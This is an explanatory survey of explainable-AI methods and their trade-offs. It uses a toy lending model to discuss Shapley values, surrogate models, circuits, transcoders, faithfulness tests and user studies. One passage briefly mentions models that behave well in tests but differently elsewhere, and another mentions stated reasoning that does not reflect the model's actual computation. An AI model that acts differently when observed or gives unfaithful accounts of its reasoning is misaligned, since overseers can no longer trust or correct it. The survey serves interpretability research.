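# Trade-offs between intuitiveness, technical accuracy and computational cost in explainable AI

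## Explanations of AI systems and the people who ask for them

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that develops methods for showing people how or why an AI system arrived at its outputs. These methods are needed most for large neural networks and other models whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers set automatically during training. A bank can inspect all of these numbers and still not know why its system rejected a particular loan application.

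It is hard to produce an explanation of an AI system that is easy to understand, describes the system accurately and takes little computing. A one-line summary usually leaves out part of what the system does, most people cannot follow a full technical account, and some methods that are both clearer and more accurate need a great deal of computing.

*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli et al., 2025) traces the problem of explaining AI systems back to MYCIN, a medical AI system of the 1970s with a substantial explanation component. In the 1980s the computer scientist Michalski proposed that people should be able to interpret machine learning results in natural language, and by the 1990s researchers were trying to make sense of neural networks. The term XAI came later and is generally attributed to a project at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

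### What counts as an explanation

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an explanation as the evidence, support or reasoning related to a system's output or process. For a loan application, the output is the decision to approve or deny it, and the process is everything behind that decision, including the system's design and the data that went into it. The definition is deliberately broad and sets no standard of quality, so an explanation that is false or that nobody can follow still counts as one.

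People who ask for an explanation of an AI system's decision often want to understand the facts behind it rather than the system itself. Martens and colleagues point out that asking why the system denied someone credit is different from asking why that person is not creditworthy. A credit model may rely on information, such as a postcode, that predicts repayment without causing it. A truthful explanation of the model would then cite the postcode, but it would not tell the applicant what makes people default.

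### A small lending model

An example small enough to hold in the head makes the rest easier to follow. Suppose a lender uses a model that checks four yes/no conditions:

- A: the applicant has a steady income
- B: the applicant has low debt
- C: the applicant has a guarantor, someone who promises to repay if the borrower does not
- D: the applicant has a long savings record

The model approves an applicant if (A and B) or (C and D). Four yes/no conditions make 16 possible applicants, and the model approves 7 of them. Real credit models use far more inputs, and their rules usually can't be written on one line. This rule is short enough to read in full, so anyone can check an explanation against it.

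### Four kinds of explanation

A **feature attribution** gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. For one applicant to the lending model, that means four numbers, one for each condition. In a common version the numbers have to add up. *The Explanation Game* (2019) gives the definition:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here f(x) is the model's output for the input x, and φ₁ to φ_M are the numbers for the input's M features. The term φ₀ is a reference output, typically the model's average output or its output for a neutral input, such as an empty string for a text model.

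Many different sets of numbers satisfy that equation, so choosing one requires further conditions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, now a standard attribution method, and proved that three conditions together allow only one set. First, the numbers must add up as above. Second, a feature whose value equals the reference value must receive zero. Third, if a feature adds at least as much to the output in one model as in another, whichever other features are present, its number in that model must not be lower. Only the Shapley value meets all three conditions. It is a formula from game theory that divides a joint payoff among players according to what each adds to the groups they could join.

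*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the theorem assumes a value function, a rule for what the model's output counts as when only some of the features are present. Analysts have to choose that rule, so two of them can both compute the Shapley values for the same loan decision and get different numbers.

A **surrogate model** is a simpler model that imitates the system and is used to explain it. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented in *Why Should I Trust You?*, builds a surrogate for a single prediction by varying the input, recording how the system's output changes, and fitting a simple model to the results. Other surrogates imitate the whole system. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) used a music recommender that chose songs with 100 decision trees, which are branching sequences of yes/no tests. For some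 participants, they trained a single tree to reproduce the predictions of the 100 and used it to explain the recommendations.

Attributions and surrogates overlap. When a surrogate is a weighted sum, its weights are a feature attribution, and Lundberg and Lee treat any explanation of a prediction as a model itself.

Both of these relate inputs to outputs, but a researcher can also explain what happens inside a neural network by identifying a **circuit**, a small part of the network that she claims carries out a particular behaviour. Suppose the lender had trained a neural network with thousands of units and the network had learned the four-condition rule. A researcher might find a dozen units that become active only when an applicant has both a steady income and low debt. If she switches them off and the network stops approving people on that ground, she has some evidence that those units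 are the circuit for that behaviour. This work needs full access to the network, which an outsider may not have. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) lists developers as the audience that circuit tracing fits best.

Language models, the AI systems that generate text, can also provide **written reasoning** for their decisions. A language model that assesses a loan application might write that the applicant has a guarantor but only a short savings record, and then recommend refusal. This is the easiest of the four kinds of explanation to read because it uses ordinary sentences. But the same model generates both the reasoning and the recommendation, and the reasoning is not guaranteed to describe the computation behind the decision.

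### Local and global explanations

A local explanation covers one output, and a global explanation covers the system's behaviour on all inputs. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, add a level in between, the cohort, for explanations that cover a subgroup. The lending model's rule is a global explanation. A local explanation for a refused applicant might be that a long savings record would have changed the decision. This is a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change in the input that would have changed the output.

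People can misinterpret local explanations in two ways. First, they may apply an explanation to other cases. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, note that users often assume an explanation for one input also holds for inputs that look similar to them. The advice about savings is right for an applicant who has only a guarantor, but useless to one who has only a steady income. Second, people may think a local explanation is the only one. An applicant with a steady income and a guarantor, but neither low debt nor a long savings record, could have got the loan by correcting either problem, so "your debt is too high" and "your savings record is too short" are both correct explanations of the refusal.

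### Who asks, and what they have to decide

Dhar and colleagues sort the people who need explanations by their knowledge and goals. The person affected, such as a patient or a bank customer, typically knows little about either the subject or the technology. This person has to decide whether to accept the outcome, contest it, or change something and try again. Martens and colleagues describe a rejected borrower who receives a list of the 100 most important features. The list may be correct, but the borrower needed to know only that an extra $200 of income would have been enough for approval.

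The **operator** uses the system at work. Operators such as doctors and bankers know their own field well but the technology much less, and they must decide whether to act on the system's output. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), which derives its audiences from legal requirements, includes people who monitor a system and can stop it, as well as people who must approve every output before it takes effect. Operators may also have to defend their actions afterwards, a need that *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) lists alongside making the decision.

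An **auditor** has to decide whether the system as a whole meets a standard for fairness, reliability or legal compliance. An explanation of a single refusal can satisfy the applicant but give the auditor little evidence for that decision. In another example from Martens and colleagues, a bank truthfully tells a woman that she would have got her loan with a higher income, a longer job tenure and a smaller request. The bank withholds the fact that the system would also have approved her had she been a man. She can use the answer she received, but an auditor would need the withheld fact to assess whether the system is fair.

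These lists do not include **alignment researchers** by name. AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Part of the work is searching for hidden faults, such as a model that behaves well in tests but differently elsewhere. The researchers have to decide whether a system is fit to release. The nearest group in Dhar and colleagues' scheme is developers, who need faithful, fine-grained explanations.

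These audiences can tolerate different errors. Subhash and colleagues compare a loan applicant with a scientist who studies a model of protein interactions. The applicant wants a short list of features with no false entries, because acting on a listed feature should change the result. The scientist has time for a long list and can rule out false entries, but an omission may hide a discovery. A researcher looking for hidden faults is much more like the scientist, because a false lead wastes some time, while an omission may leave the fault in a system that the public uses.

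In practice, explanations of AI systems have often served other audiences before the people those systems affect. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) drew on interviews and found that local explanations were used mainly by engineers and data scientists to check models before release, and that end users seldom saw them.

### Intuitiveness, technical accuracy and computational cost

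*Intuitiveness* is how readily a given audience can understand an explanation and use it correctly. It depends on the audience, so an explanation that is intuitive to an engineer can be opaque to a borrower, and measuring it takes experiments with people. *Technical accuracy* is how correctly, and in how much detail, an explanation describes the system. Its main component is *faithfulness*, the degree to which the explanation matches the system's actual behaviour or inner workings. Researchers have devised a range of tests for faithfulness. *Computational cost* is the computing needed to produce or check an explanation, and doesn't include people's working time.

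An explanation can be technically inaccurate in two ways, which Kulesza and colleagues describe with terms borrowed from formal logic. An explanation has *soundness* when everything in it is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and *completeness* when it covers everything that determines the output ("the whole truth"). For example, the statement that the lending model approves anyone with a steady income and low debt is sound but incomplete, because it omits the applicants who are approved with a guarantor and a long savings record. The statement that the model approves anyone who meets at least two of the four conditions includes every condition but is unsound, because the model refuses an applicant who has only a steady income and a guarantor.

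Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness and completeness separately. They lowered soundness by explaining the recommender with the single tree instead of the 100, or with a tree that tested only one feature of a song. They lowered completeness by telling participants about fewer of the 15 similar listeners whose tastes the recommender had used, and by leaving out other information, such as the recommender's level of certainty for each choice.

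The word "completeness" has other meanings in the literature. Sokol and Flach use it for how well an explanation generalises beyond the case that produced it. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) uses it for how accurately an explanation describes a system's operation, and notes that one can always give a perfectly complete explanation of a neural network in this sense by revealing all of its mathematical operations and parameters. Hardly anyone could learn much from reading such an explanation.

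### Technical accuracy and model accuracy

*Model accuracy* is how often the system itself is right. Phillips and colleagues separate it from the accuracy of explanations. A statement of the lending model's rule would explain the model perfectly even if the model were terrible at predicting who repays. An explanation of a model that is nearly always right can also be completely false.

The debate about "accuracy against interpretability" concerns the accuracy of the model. In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) set out the disputed claim that, for some real-world tasks, improving a model's performance necessarily makes it less explainable. Cynthia Rudin, the claim's best-known critic, argues that among the many models that do almost equally well on a task, there is typically at least one simple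 enough to understand. Crook and colleagues think this is unlikely to hold for every task. They argue that decades of work on images and language with simpler models and hand-made features did not reach the performance of neural networks.

*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) argues that accuracy and interpretability conflict when no accurate model is interpretable, and that not every explanation method restricts the choice of model. For example, a lender that keeps its neural network and adds a feature attribution afterwards loses no model accuracy, but the attribution may not be a technically accurate description of the network.

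### The Pareto frontier

The Pareto frontier is the set of options from which nobody can improve one property without worsening another. For example, three explanations of a large credit model might differ in brevity and in how often a reader who relies on them would predict the model's decision correctly. With a one-line summary, the reader could predict the decision for 80 of 100 applicants, with a careful paragraph 95, and with a careless paragraph of the same length 85. The careless paragraph is off the frontier because replacing it with the careful one improves the predictions without adding length, so that change involves no trade-off. The one-line summary and the careful paragraph are both on the frontier, and choosing between them is a trade-off in the strict sense because it means giving up either brevity or some correct predictions.

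LIME and SHAP show the trade-off between simplicity and informativeness in practice. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes LIME's attributions as simpler, because they can highlight just a few features, and SHAP's as more informative, because they summarise what happens when different groups of features are missing. *Explaining Explanations* recommends judging a method by how it behaves along the whole curve from the most readable explanation to the most complete.

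The amount of computation each option requires can change which ones belong on the frontier. If the careful paragraph took an hour to compute and the careless one took a second, the careless paragraph would return to the frontier, because the careful one would no longer be at least as good in every respect.

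## Intuitiveness: when an explanation helps a person understand

People call an explanation intuitive when it is short, when its terms are familiar, when it convinces them, or when it helps them predict what the system will do. These properties often occur together, but an explanation can have one without the others, which is easy to overlook when measuring only one. The lending model approves anyone with a steady income and low debt, or with a guarantor and a long savings record, and it is small enough to show how the properties can differ.

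### Short, familiar, convincing and useful

Suppose the lender's staff call the first pair of conditions "profile P" and the second pair "profile Q". The whole rule is then "approve P or Q", which is short and correct but useless to an applicant who doesn't know the two names. A table of all 16 possible applicants, described in everyday words and marked "approved" or "refused", is much longer, but she can find her own row and see the decision.

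An explanation can be convincing without helping people predict what the model will do. Most applicants would probably believe "The model favours people who have shown they are careful with money", because it is short and familiar, but they couldn't use it to work out whether a steady income and a guarantor are enough. Researchers use *plausibility* to mean how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. A useful explanation can also be implausible. If the model refused everyone who applied after midnight, people who were told this could predict those refusals perfectly, but many of them would not believe it.

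Comparing a reader's predictions with the system's outputs shows how well an explanation helps the reader predict the system. Someone who knows nothing about the lending model and always guesses "refused" is correct for 9 of the 16 applicants. Someone who believes that any two of the four conditions are enough is correct for 12. Someone who has heard only about income and debt, and takes that for the whole rule, is correct for 13. Someone who knows the full rule is correct for all 16.

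Intuitiveness includes whether people can use an explanation correctly, so it is closer to usefulness for prediction than to brevity, familiarity or plausibility. Those three still matter, because short explanations in familiar terms usually take less effort to read, and people may ignore an explanation they find implausible. But a reader can be given an explanation with all three qualities and still not understand the system.

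### How people explain things to each other

Miller (2018) argues in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that most AI researchers rely on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good, and that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user. He surveyed more than 250 philosophy, psychology and cognitive science publications on how people explain things, and drew four main findings.

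People who ask for an explanation want to know why one thing happened instead of another, even if they mention only the thing that happened. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant whose only strength is a guarantor. If she asks why it approved her brother, who has a guarantor and a long savings record, the answer is that she lacks the savings record. If she asks why it approved a colleague with a steady income and low debt, the answer is that she has neither. Both answers are correct, but each answers only one of the questions.

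People also rarely expect an explanation to give the complete cause of an event. Instead, they pick one or two causes from a very large number. Miller notes that cognitive biases influence this choice, so people do not always pick the most important cause.

His third finding is that causes explain better than probabilities do. A loan applicant who is told that most people with a similar record default will not be satisfied without a reason why those people default. This makes it hard to give a satisfying explanation of a credit model that relies on something like a postcode, which may predict default without causing it. Finally, explanations are social, in that the explainer adjusts what she says to what she believes the other person already knows, usually in a conversation.

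These findings suggest that an explanation can be short and still useful if it addresses the contrast the person has in mind and leaves out everything else. But they come from research on how people explain things to each other, so the same form may not work on a screen. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a loan-decision experiment in which participants who received counterfactual explanations reported understanding their explanations less well than participants who received feature-based ones. This is surprising because counterfactual explanations are contrastive. One possible reason is that the software, rather than the participants, chose the contrast. The ratings are self-reports, so they don't measure how well each group could have predicted the system's behavior.

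### Length and unfamiliar terms

Several experiments have measured how much harder explanations become to follow as they grow. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, gave 1,000 participants models that researchers usually consider easy to interpret. The participants had to run a model on an input by hand, or work out how a small change to the input would affect its prediction. They made more mistakes as the number of operations in the calculation rose.

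In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) distinguished three sources of difficulty besides operations: the size of an explanation, the number of new concepts in it, and the number of times its terms recur. They recruited 600 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and told them that a system had learned the food preferences or medical treatments of a group of aliens. The researchers used aliens so that participants would not rely on what they already knew about food or medicine. Each participant saw an alien's situation, a set of if-then rules and a recommendation, and had to say whether the recommendation followed from the rules.

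Each extra line of rules added three to four seconds to the time people took to answer correctly. A new concept, such as "windy" for "coughing or checking the news", added about eight seconds in the food version and five in the medical one. Participants answered 12 to 15 seconds faster when the rule spelled the concept out instead of naming it, although the researchers had expected names to save time by keeping the rules tidy.

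Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people for their follow-up study, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, and added two tasks. Participants had to predict the system's recommendation in one, and in the other decide whether a change to the alien's situation would change whether the recommendation suited it. This time an extra line added only about one second to response times, and a new concept about six. As before, people answered faster when the explanation spelled a concept out than when it named it, here by 8 to 13 seconds. So "approve P or Q" may well be slower to use than the longer rule it abbreviates, even for readers who have the definitions in front of them.

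The form of the explanation made little difference to how often people were right in either experiment, and the difference in the second was not statistically significant. Both teams told participants to put accuracy before speed, so most of the difficulty of complex explanations probably showed up as extra time rather than as errors. Lage and colleagues also excluded everyone who failed the practice questions, which was more than half of the people they had recruited. Their results describe readers who can already follow rules of this kind and take the time to do it, and may not apply to a bank customer who skims a letter.

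### When more detail helps

Designers often measure brevity instead of intuitiveness because they can count lines or features without recruiting study participants. However, larger models are sometimes easier to understand. Narayanan and colleagues cite two earlier papers that found this, one of them by Allahyari and Lavesson (2011). The music recommender experiment by Kulesza and colleagues shows in more detail how extra information can help.

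They recruited 17 people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science, and played each of them up to eight recommended songs. The participants had explanations on paper, and after every song a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it. Kulesza and colleagues then scored each person's understanding by subtracting incorrect statements about the recommender from correct ones and converting the result to a scale from 0 to 10. Four groups received different explanations:

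| Reason given for each song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process | Understanding scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sample of the 100 decision trees | 15 | Yes | Three of the four highest |
| A tree with one feature | 15 | Yes | Second-highest average |
| A single tree imitating the 100 | 10 | No | Mostly near the bottom |
| A sample of the 100 decision trees | 5 | No | Among the lowest |

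Kulesza and colleagues concluded that completeness did more for understanding than soundness. They had expected the fullest explanation to overload people and the moderate one to be the best compromise, but the opposite happened.

Explanations that were sound but incomplete worked poorly. The participants who saw the real decision trees asked more questions and expressed more uncertainty (7.0 such remarks each, against 3.3 for the others). They also looked at the overview about half as often as people with the one-feature explanation. Some of them seem to have focused on a complicated page and missed the simple diagram that would have explained it.

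Oversimplifying also caused problems. The three lowest ratings of trust in the explanations all came from people who saw only one feature for each song. One of them could not understand why the sheet kept listing loudness and nothing else. She was right to be suspicious, because the recommender did use other features. These participants also rated their explanations as incomplete, although they had received as much information as anyone apart from the reasons for each song.

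Lage and colleagues reasonably cite this study for the importance of completeness, but its evidence is limited. Each group had only four or five people. Only the two more successful groups had the overview diagram, so the diagram may account for much of the apparent benefit of completeness. No group received an explanation that was both very incomplete and very unsound, so the experiment did not test the one-sentence explanations that many commercial recommenders offer.

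Still, the study shows that people can misunderstand a system when its explanation is brief. Every participant assumed at some point that the recommender used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though all of them had a full list of its inputs. Readers guess at what an explanation leaves out, and a shorter one leaves out more. On the other hand, Kulesza and colleagues mention work by Rosson and others in which programmers understood programs up to 100 times faster with short explanations than with traditional teaching. But those programmers could also try things out for themselves, which may have helped them work out what the explanations left out.

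Reducing the work a reader has to do to get the answer she needs is a better goal than reducing the number of words. Cutting lines she would never use helps, but she may have to work harder if a definition or an overview is cut, because she has to reconstruct what is missing.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

An explanation that helps people predict a system's output may not help them notice when that output is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,800 participants in total (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added the results.

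In the first experiment, 1,250 people were split into five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, with the numbers inside it either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. The researchers built the two models to give identical rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any difference between the four groups with a model came from how it looked on the screen.

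For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. The 2021 version of the paper gives the average errors in guessing the model's prediction:

| | Two features | Eight features |
|---|---|---|
| Internals visible | $132,000 | $261,000 |
| Internals hidden | $206,000 | $239,000 |

Transparency made the model more intuitive only when the model was small. People who could see inside the small model were much better at predicting its output, but those who could see inside the larger one did worse than any other group.

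Being better able to predict the model's output did not help people use it better. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have benefited from following it closely. People who saw the small transparent model followed it no more closely than people who saw the large hidden one. They reported slightly more confidence in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect this. The difference in confidence disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and lower apartment prices.

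The last two apartments were traps. One, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the model's internals stayed closer to this inflated figure than people who saw only its predictions, although the researchers had expected them to be better at correcting it. The repeat experiment had the same result. The other trap was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people who could see the internals also estimated its price less accurately.

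The researchers suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw any model, and transparency no longer made them worse at correcting mistakes. In the fourth, some participants saw a message pointing out that the apartment was unusual. The harm from transparency also disappeared for them, but it remained for those who saw no message. These results support the idea of information overload. However, the participants were members of the public doing a short online task, and a professional valuer might notice a third bathroom without help.

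The experiment suggests that predicting a model's output should not be the only test of understanding. A person who works out that the model adds $350,000 per bathroom can predict its price for the unusual apartment. To catch the model's mistake, she also has to ask whether a third bathroom is worth that much in such a small apartment, and the explanation did not prompt people to do so.

### Feeling that one understands

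Testing whether an explanation helps a person understand takes experiments with tasks that have right answers. Asking people whether they understood is easier, but their answers are unreliable. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that people believe they know how everyday things such as bicycles and zippers work until someone asks them to explain the mechanism in detail. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts that their confidence then drops sharply. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

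Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion in explanations of AI systems. They gave non-technical users a spreadsheet-like interface that showed SHAP attributions for individual predictions. Forty people took part in moderated sessions and 107 took part online. Participants used these local explanations to infer how the model behaved in general, but their sense of understanding fell when the researchers examined it. Technical knowledge may not protect people from this overconfidence. The 2021 paper on apartment prices cites a study by Kaur and others in which data scientists overtrusted and misused SHAP and another explanation tool.

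People's ratings of their own understanding can also be too low. *Better Together?* (2024) describes earlier studies in which detailed explanations of a model's internals improved people's measured understanding but lowered their own ratings of it. In another study, people who had received no explanation rated their understanding higher than people who had received a faithful one. The paper suggests that this happens because an explanation shows people how much there is to know. Someone who has seen only the lending model's decisions may think its rule is simple, and reading half of the rule would show them that there is more to learn. The paper suggests also asking participants how much information they think is available, so that a lower rating doesn't automatically count against an explanation.

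A designer who chose between explanations by these ratings could therefore pick the one people learned less from. The ratings do carry some information. In the alien experiments, people found explanations harder to use when they took longer to use them, and Lage and colleagues suggest that preferences may track real difficulty. But they note that participants earned more per hour by finishing quickly, which could have produced the same pattern.

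The problem is more pressing for explanations written by language models, because they write fluently. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) compared charts explaining an AI system's decisions with the same charts accompanied by text from a language model. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding and of their trust in the AI, and a statistical analysis linked the increase in trust to the increase in felt understanding. The ratings alone don't show whether the text also made people better at predicting the AI's decisions, which might give the extra trust some basis, or only made the charts feel clearer, in which case people trusted the system more without knowing more about it.

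*Irresponsible Counselors* argues that the second case is a real danger when people ask language models for personal advice. A fluent, confident answer that uses examples from their own lives can make a problem feel settled, so they are less likely to check the answer with anyone else. This is an argument and not an experimental result, but it fits Chromik and colleagues' observation that participants lost some confidence when somebody examined their understanding. A person alone with a chatbot usually has nobody to do that.

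## Technical accuracy: when an explanation is true of the system

People can feel that they understand a system, and even predict it well, after reading an explanation that misdescribes how it works. So to test technical accuracy, researchers have to compare the explanation with the system itself, using either its outputs or its internal workings. The two comparisons can give different results.

### Faithfulness to outputs and faithfulness to mechanism

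An explanation is faithful to a system's outputs if it predicts them, and faithful to the system's mechanism if it correctly describes what causes them. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls these behavioural and explanatory faithfulness.

Suppose the lender has trained a neural network on its rule. The network first checks whether each pair of conditions is complete (a steady income with low debt, a guarantor with a long savings record), then approves anyone with at least one complete pair. An engineer describes it as a points system in which applicants get one point for each complete pair, lose one point if they meet all four conditions, and are approved if they end up with a point. This description gives the right decision for all 16 possible applicants, but it is unfaithful to the mechanism because nothing in the network subtracts a point.

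Tools for explaining real neural networks can fail in the same way. A transcoder is a substitute for part of a network, built from components that researchers can read more easily. A cross-layer transcoder covers several layers together. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a test on a small artificial model of yes/no logic with a known mechanism. The transcoders could replace a multi-step circuit with a sum of one-step circuits that behaved the same.

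Anthropic's interpretability researchers point out in the Transformer Circuits Thread that a transcoder has to reproduce the network's internal state after each step, which puts some limit on how much its mechanism can differ from the network's. Two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every operation would probably be the same program. Even so, the researchers could construct small examples in which a transcoder's mechanism differed from the real one. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that such a transcoder may rely on shortcuts or memorised cases, and so fail on unfamiliar data. One proposed remedy is to penalise the transcoder during training when small changes to the input affect its output differently from how they affect the network's.

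An explanation that matches the model's outputs is enough for a loan applicant who only wants to know whether she will be approved. An engineer who wants to change the network, or predict how it will handle untested inputs, needs to know how the network produces its outputs.

### How the choice of inputs changes the score

An explanation's faithfulness score depends on the inputs used to measure it. For example, the statement that the lender approves anyone who meets at least two of the four conditions is wrong for the four types of applicant who meet exactly one condition from each pair. If all 16 types are equally common, the statement is right 75% of the time. If those four types make up only 2% of applicants, the same statement about the same model is right 98% of the time.

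The average also hides the worst case. For an applicant of one of those four types, the statement is always wrong. Subhash and colleagues treat evenness across groups as a separate property of explanations, because it can be unfair if explanations are more accurate for some groups than for others. If most of that 2% came from one ethnic group, an auditor would need to know, but could not learn it from the 98% figure.

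An older forum post, *Using mechanistic interpretability to find in-distribution failure in toy transformer*, compares two tiny language models that predict sequences of letters. Their error scores on ordinary test data were close, at 1.24 and 1.40. On sequences designed to differ from the training data, one measure was 0.73 for one model and 6.42 for the other. Someone who saw only the ordinary scores might have thought either model was a good substitute for the other.

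Some metrics deliberately use averages. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, score an explanation's stability as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is how much it changes on average under small, ordinary disturbances such as noise in the data. If 99 of 100 disturbances leave an explanation unchanged and the last one changes it by 1, the score is about 0.99. An average may be good enough for a weather forecaster, but it offers little protection against someone looking for the one disturbance that changes the explanation.

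### Agreement rates

The simplest test of faithfulness is to count how often the explanation and the system give the same output. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports such a test on replacement models, which are language models with transcoders in place of some of their parts. In tests with 50 prompts for each stage of the task, the replacement for the smallest language model gave the same next token (a word or part of a word) as the original 98.7% of the time.

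A high agreement rate can mean little if one output is much more common than the others. If a lender refuses 95% of applicants, the explanation "it refuses everyone" agrees with the model 95% of the time. Agreement rates also ignore confidence. Suppose a language model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, while its replacement gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both choose the same word, so they agree, but the replacement is much less certain. The researchers therefore also measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the full sets of probabilities:

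D(p‖q) = Σ p(t) × log(p(t)/q(t))

Here p(t) is the original model's probability for token t, and q(t) is the replacement's. The result is 0 if the two distributions match exactly. In this example, with natural logarithms, it is about 0.23.

Neither measure tests the mechanism. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects to transcoders on these grounds, because a criterion based on outputs has to rate two mechanisms as equally faithful if they always give the same outputs in tests. The engineer's points system would get a perfect score on both measures.

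### Deleting or changing the named features

A feature attribution does not predict an output by itself, so researchers usually test it by changing the input. They can reset some features to baseline values and run the model again, as Subhash and colleagues describe. Resetting the features that the explanation names should change the output, while resetting all the others should leave it the same.

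A true but incomplete explanation can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Suppose an applicant meets all four lending conditions, and the explanation for her approval cites only her steady income and low debt. If the tester keeps only those two conditions, the model still approves her, so the explanation passes. If the tester removes them, the model still approves her because of her guarantor and long savings record, so the explanation fails.

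Deletion also creates odd inputs. A tester might set the floor area of a three-bathroom apartment to zero, or cover part of a photo with a grey square. The training data contained no such inputs, so the model's output may change because the input is strange and not because the deleted feature was important. Using realistic values makes the input less strange, but the tester has to decide which values are realistic. The tester could also retrain the model without the feature, but that would test a different model.

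Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, used deletion to test written reasoning. They gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked for an answer with step-by-step reasoning. They then blanked out the content of one reasoning step at a time in the question and asked again. About 10% of deletions changed the answer. Deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they made right answers wrong, although this difference was statistically clear only for ChatGPT.

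Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the stated steps often did not drive the answers. But deleting one step at a time can make steps look less important than they are. If several symptoms point to the same diagnosis, a model may use all of them and still reach that diagnosis when any one is removed. Similarly, if an applicant meets all four lending conditions, removing any one condition does not change the decision, even though the model uses only those four.

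### Disabling parts of a network

Researchers test a proposed circuit by replacing the signals that travel outside it and measuring how much the model's predictions change, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the predictions barely change, they count the circuit as faithful. *MechRL* (2026) describes this procedure for GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 attention heads, 12 further processing layers and about 32,000 connections between them.

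Interventions like these can expose errors in an explanation that matches every output. Suppose an applicant meets all four lending conditions, and the engineer disables the part of the network that detects a steady income with low debt. Under the points system, the applicant loses the point for that pair. The deduction for meeting all four conditions then cancels the point for her other pair, so the network should refuse her. But the network still detects her guarantor and long savings record, so it approves her.

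This test also has gaps. The engineer's intervention did not change the decision, so if he tried it only on applicants who meet all four conditions, he might wrongly conclude that the disabled part does nothing. Disabling parts can also put a network into an internal state that no real input would produce, just as deleting features creates odd inputs. The test identifies which parts matter but does not confirm what they do, so a researcher could find the right dozen units and still be wrong that they detect low debt.

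### The Shapley value and two models with one chart

The Shapley value, the formula behind SHAP, can be exactly right by its own definition and still not tell an auditor which model a lender uses. To calculate it, an analyst starts from the baseline input and switches the features, one at a time, to the applicant's actual values. Each feature gets credit for the change in the output when the analyst switches it. That credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

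φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S of features that excludes feature i. Here n is the total number of features, |S| is the number in the group, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S have their actual values. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The number of groups doubles with every added feature, so exact calculation soon requires a lot of computation.

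Take an applicant who meets all four lending conditions, compared with a baseline applicant who meets none, and count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. Switching on a steady income (A) changes the decision only if low debt (B) is already on and the other pair, C and D, is incomplete. This is true of three groups:

- {B}, with weight 1! × 2! / 4! = 1/12
- {B, C}, with weight 2! × 1! / 4! = 1/12
- {B, D}, with weight 2! × 1! / 4! = 1/12

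The Shapley value of a steady income is therefore 3/12, or 1/4. The calculation is the same for the other three conditions, so each also gets 1/4 and the four values add up to 1.

A stricter lender might approve only people who meet all four conditions. A steady income then changes the decision only if the other three conditions are already met, and that group has a weight of 3! × 0! / 4! = 1/4, so each condition again gets 1/4. Each condition also gets 1/4 in models that approve anyone who meets at least one, two or three of the conditions, because these models treat all four alike. An auditor with only this applicant's chart could not tell whether the model approves one of the 16 types of applicant or 15.

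She could tell the original model from the stricter one by asking what happens if the applicant loses her long savings record, because only the original would still approve the applicant. A chart for somebody with only a steady income and low debt would also distinguish them. It would show 1/2 for each of those two conditions under the original model, and 0 for every condition under the stricter model, which refuses that person.

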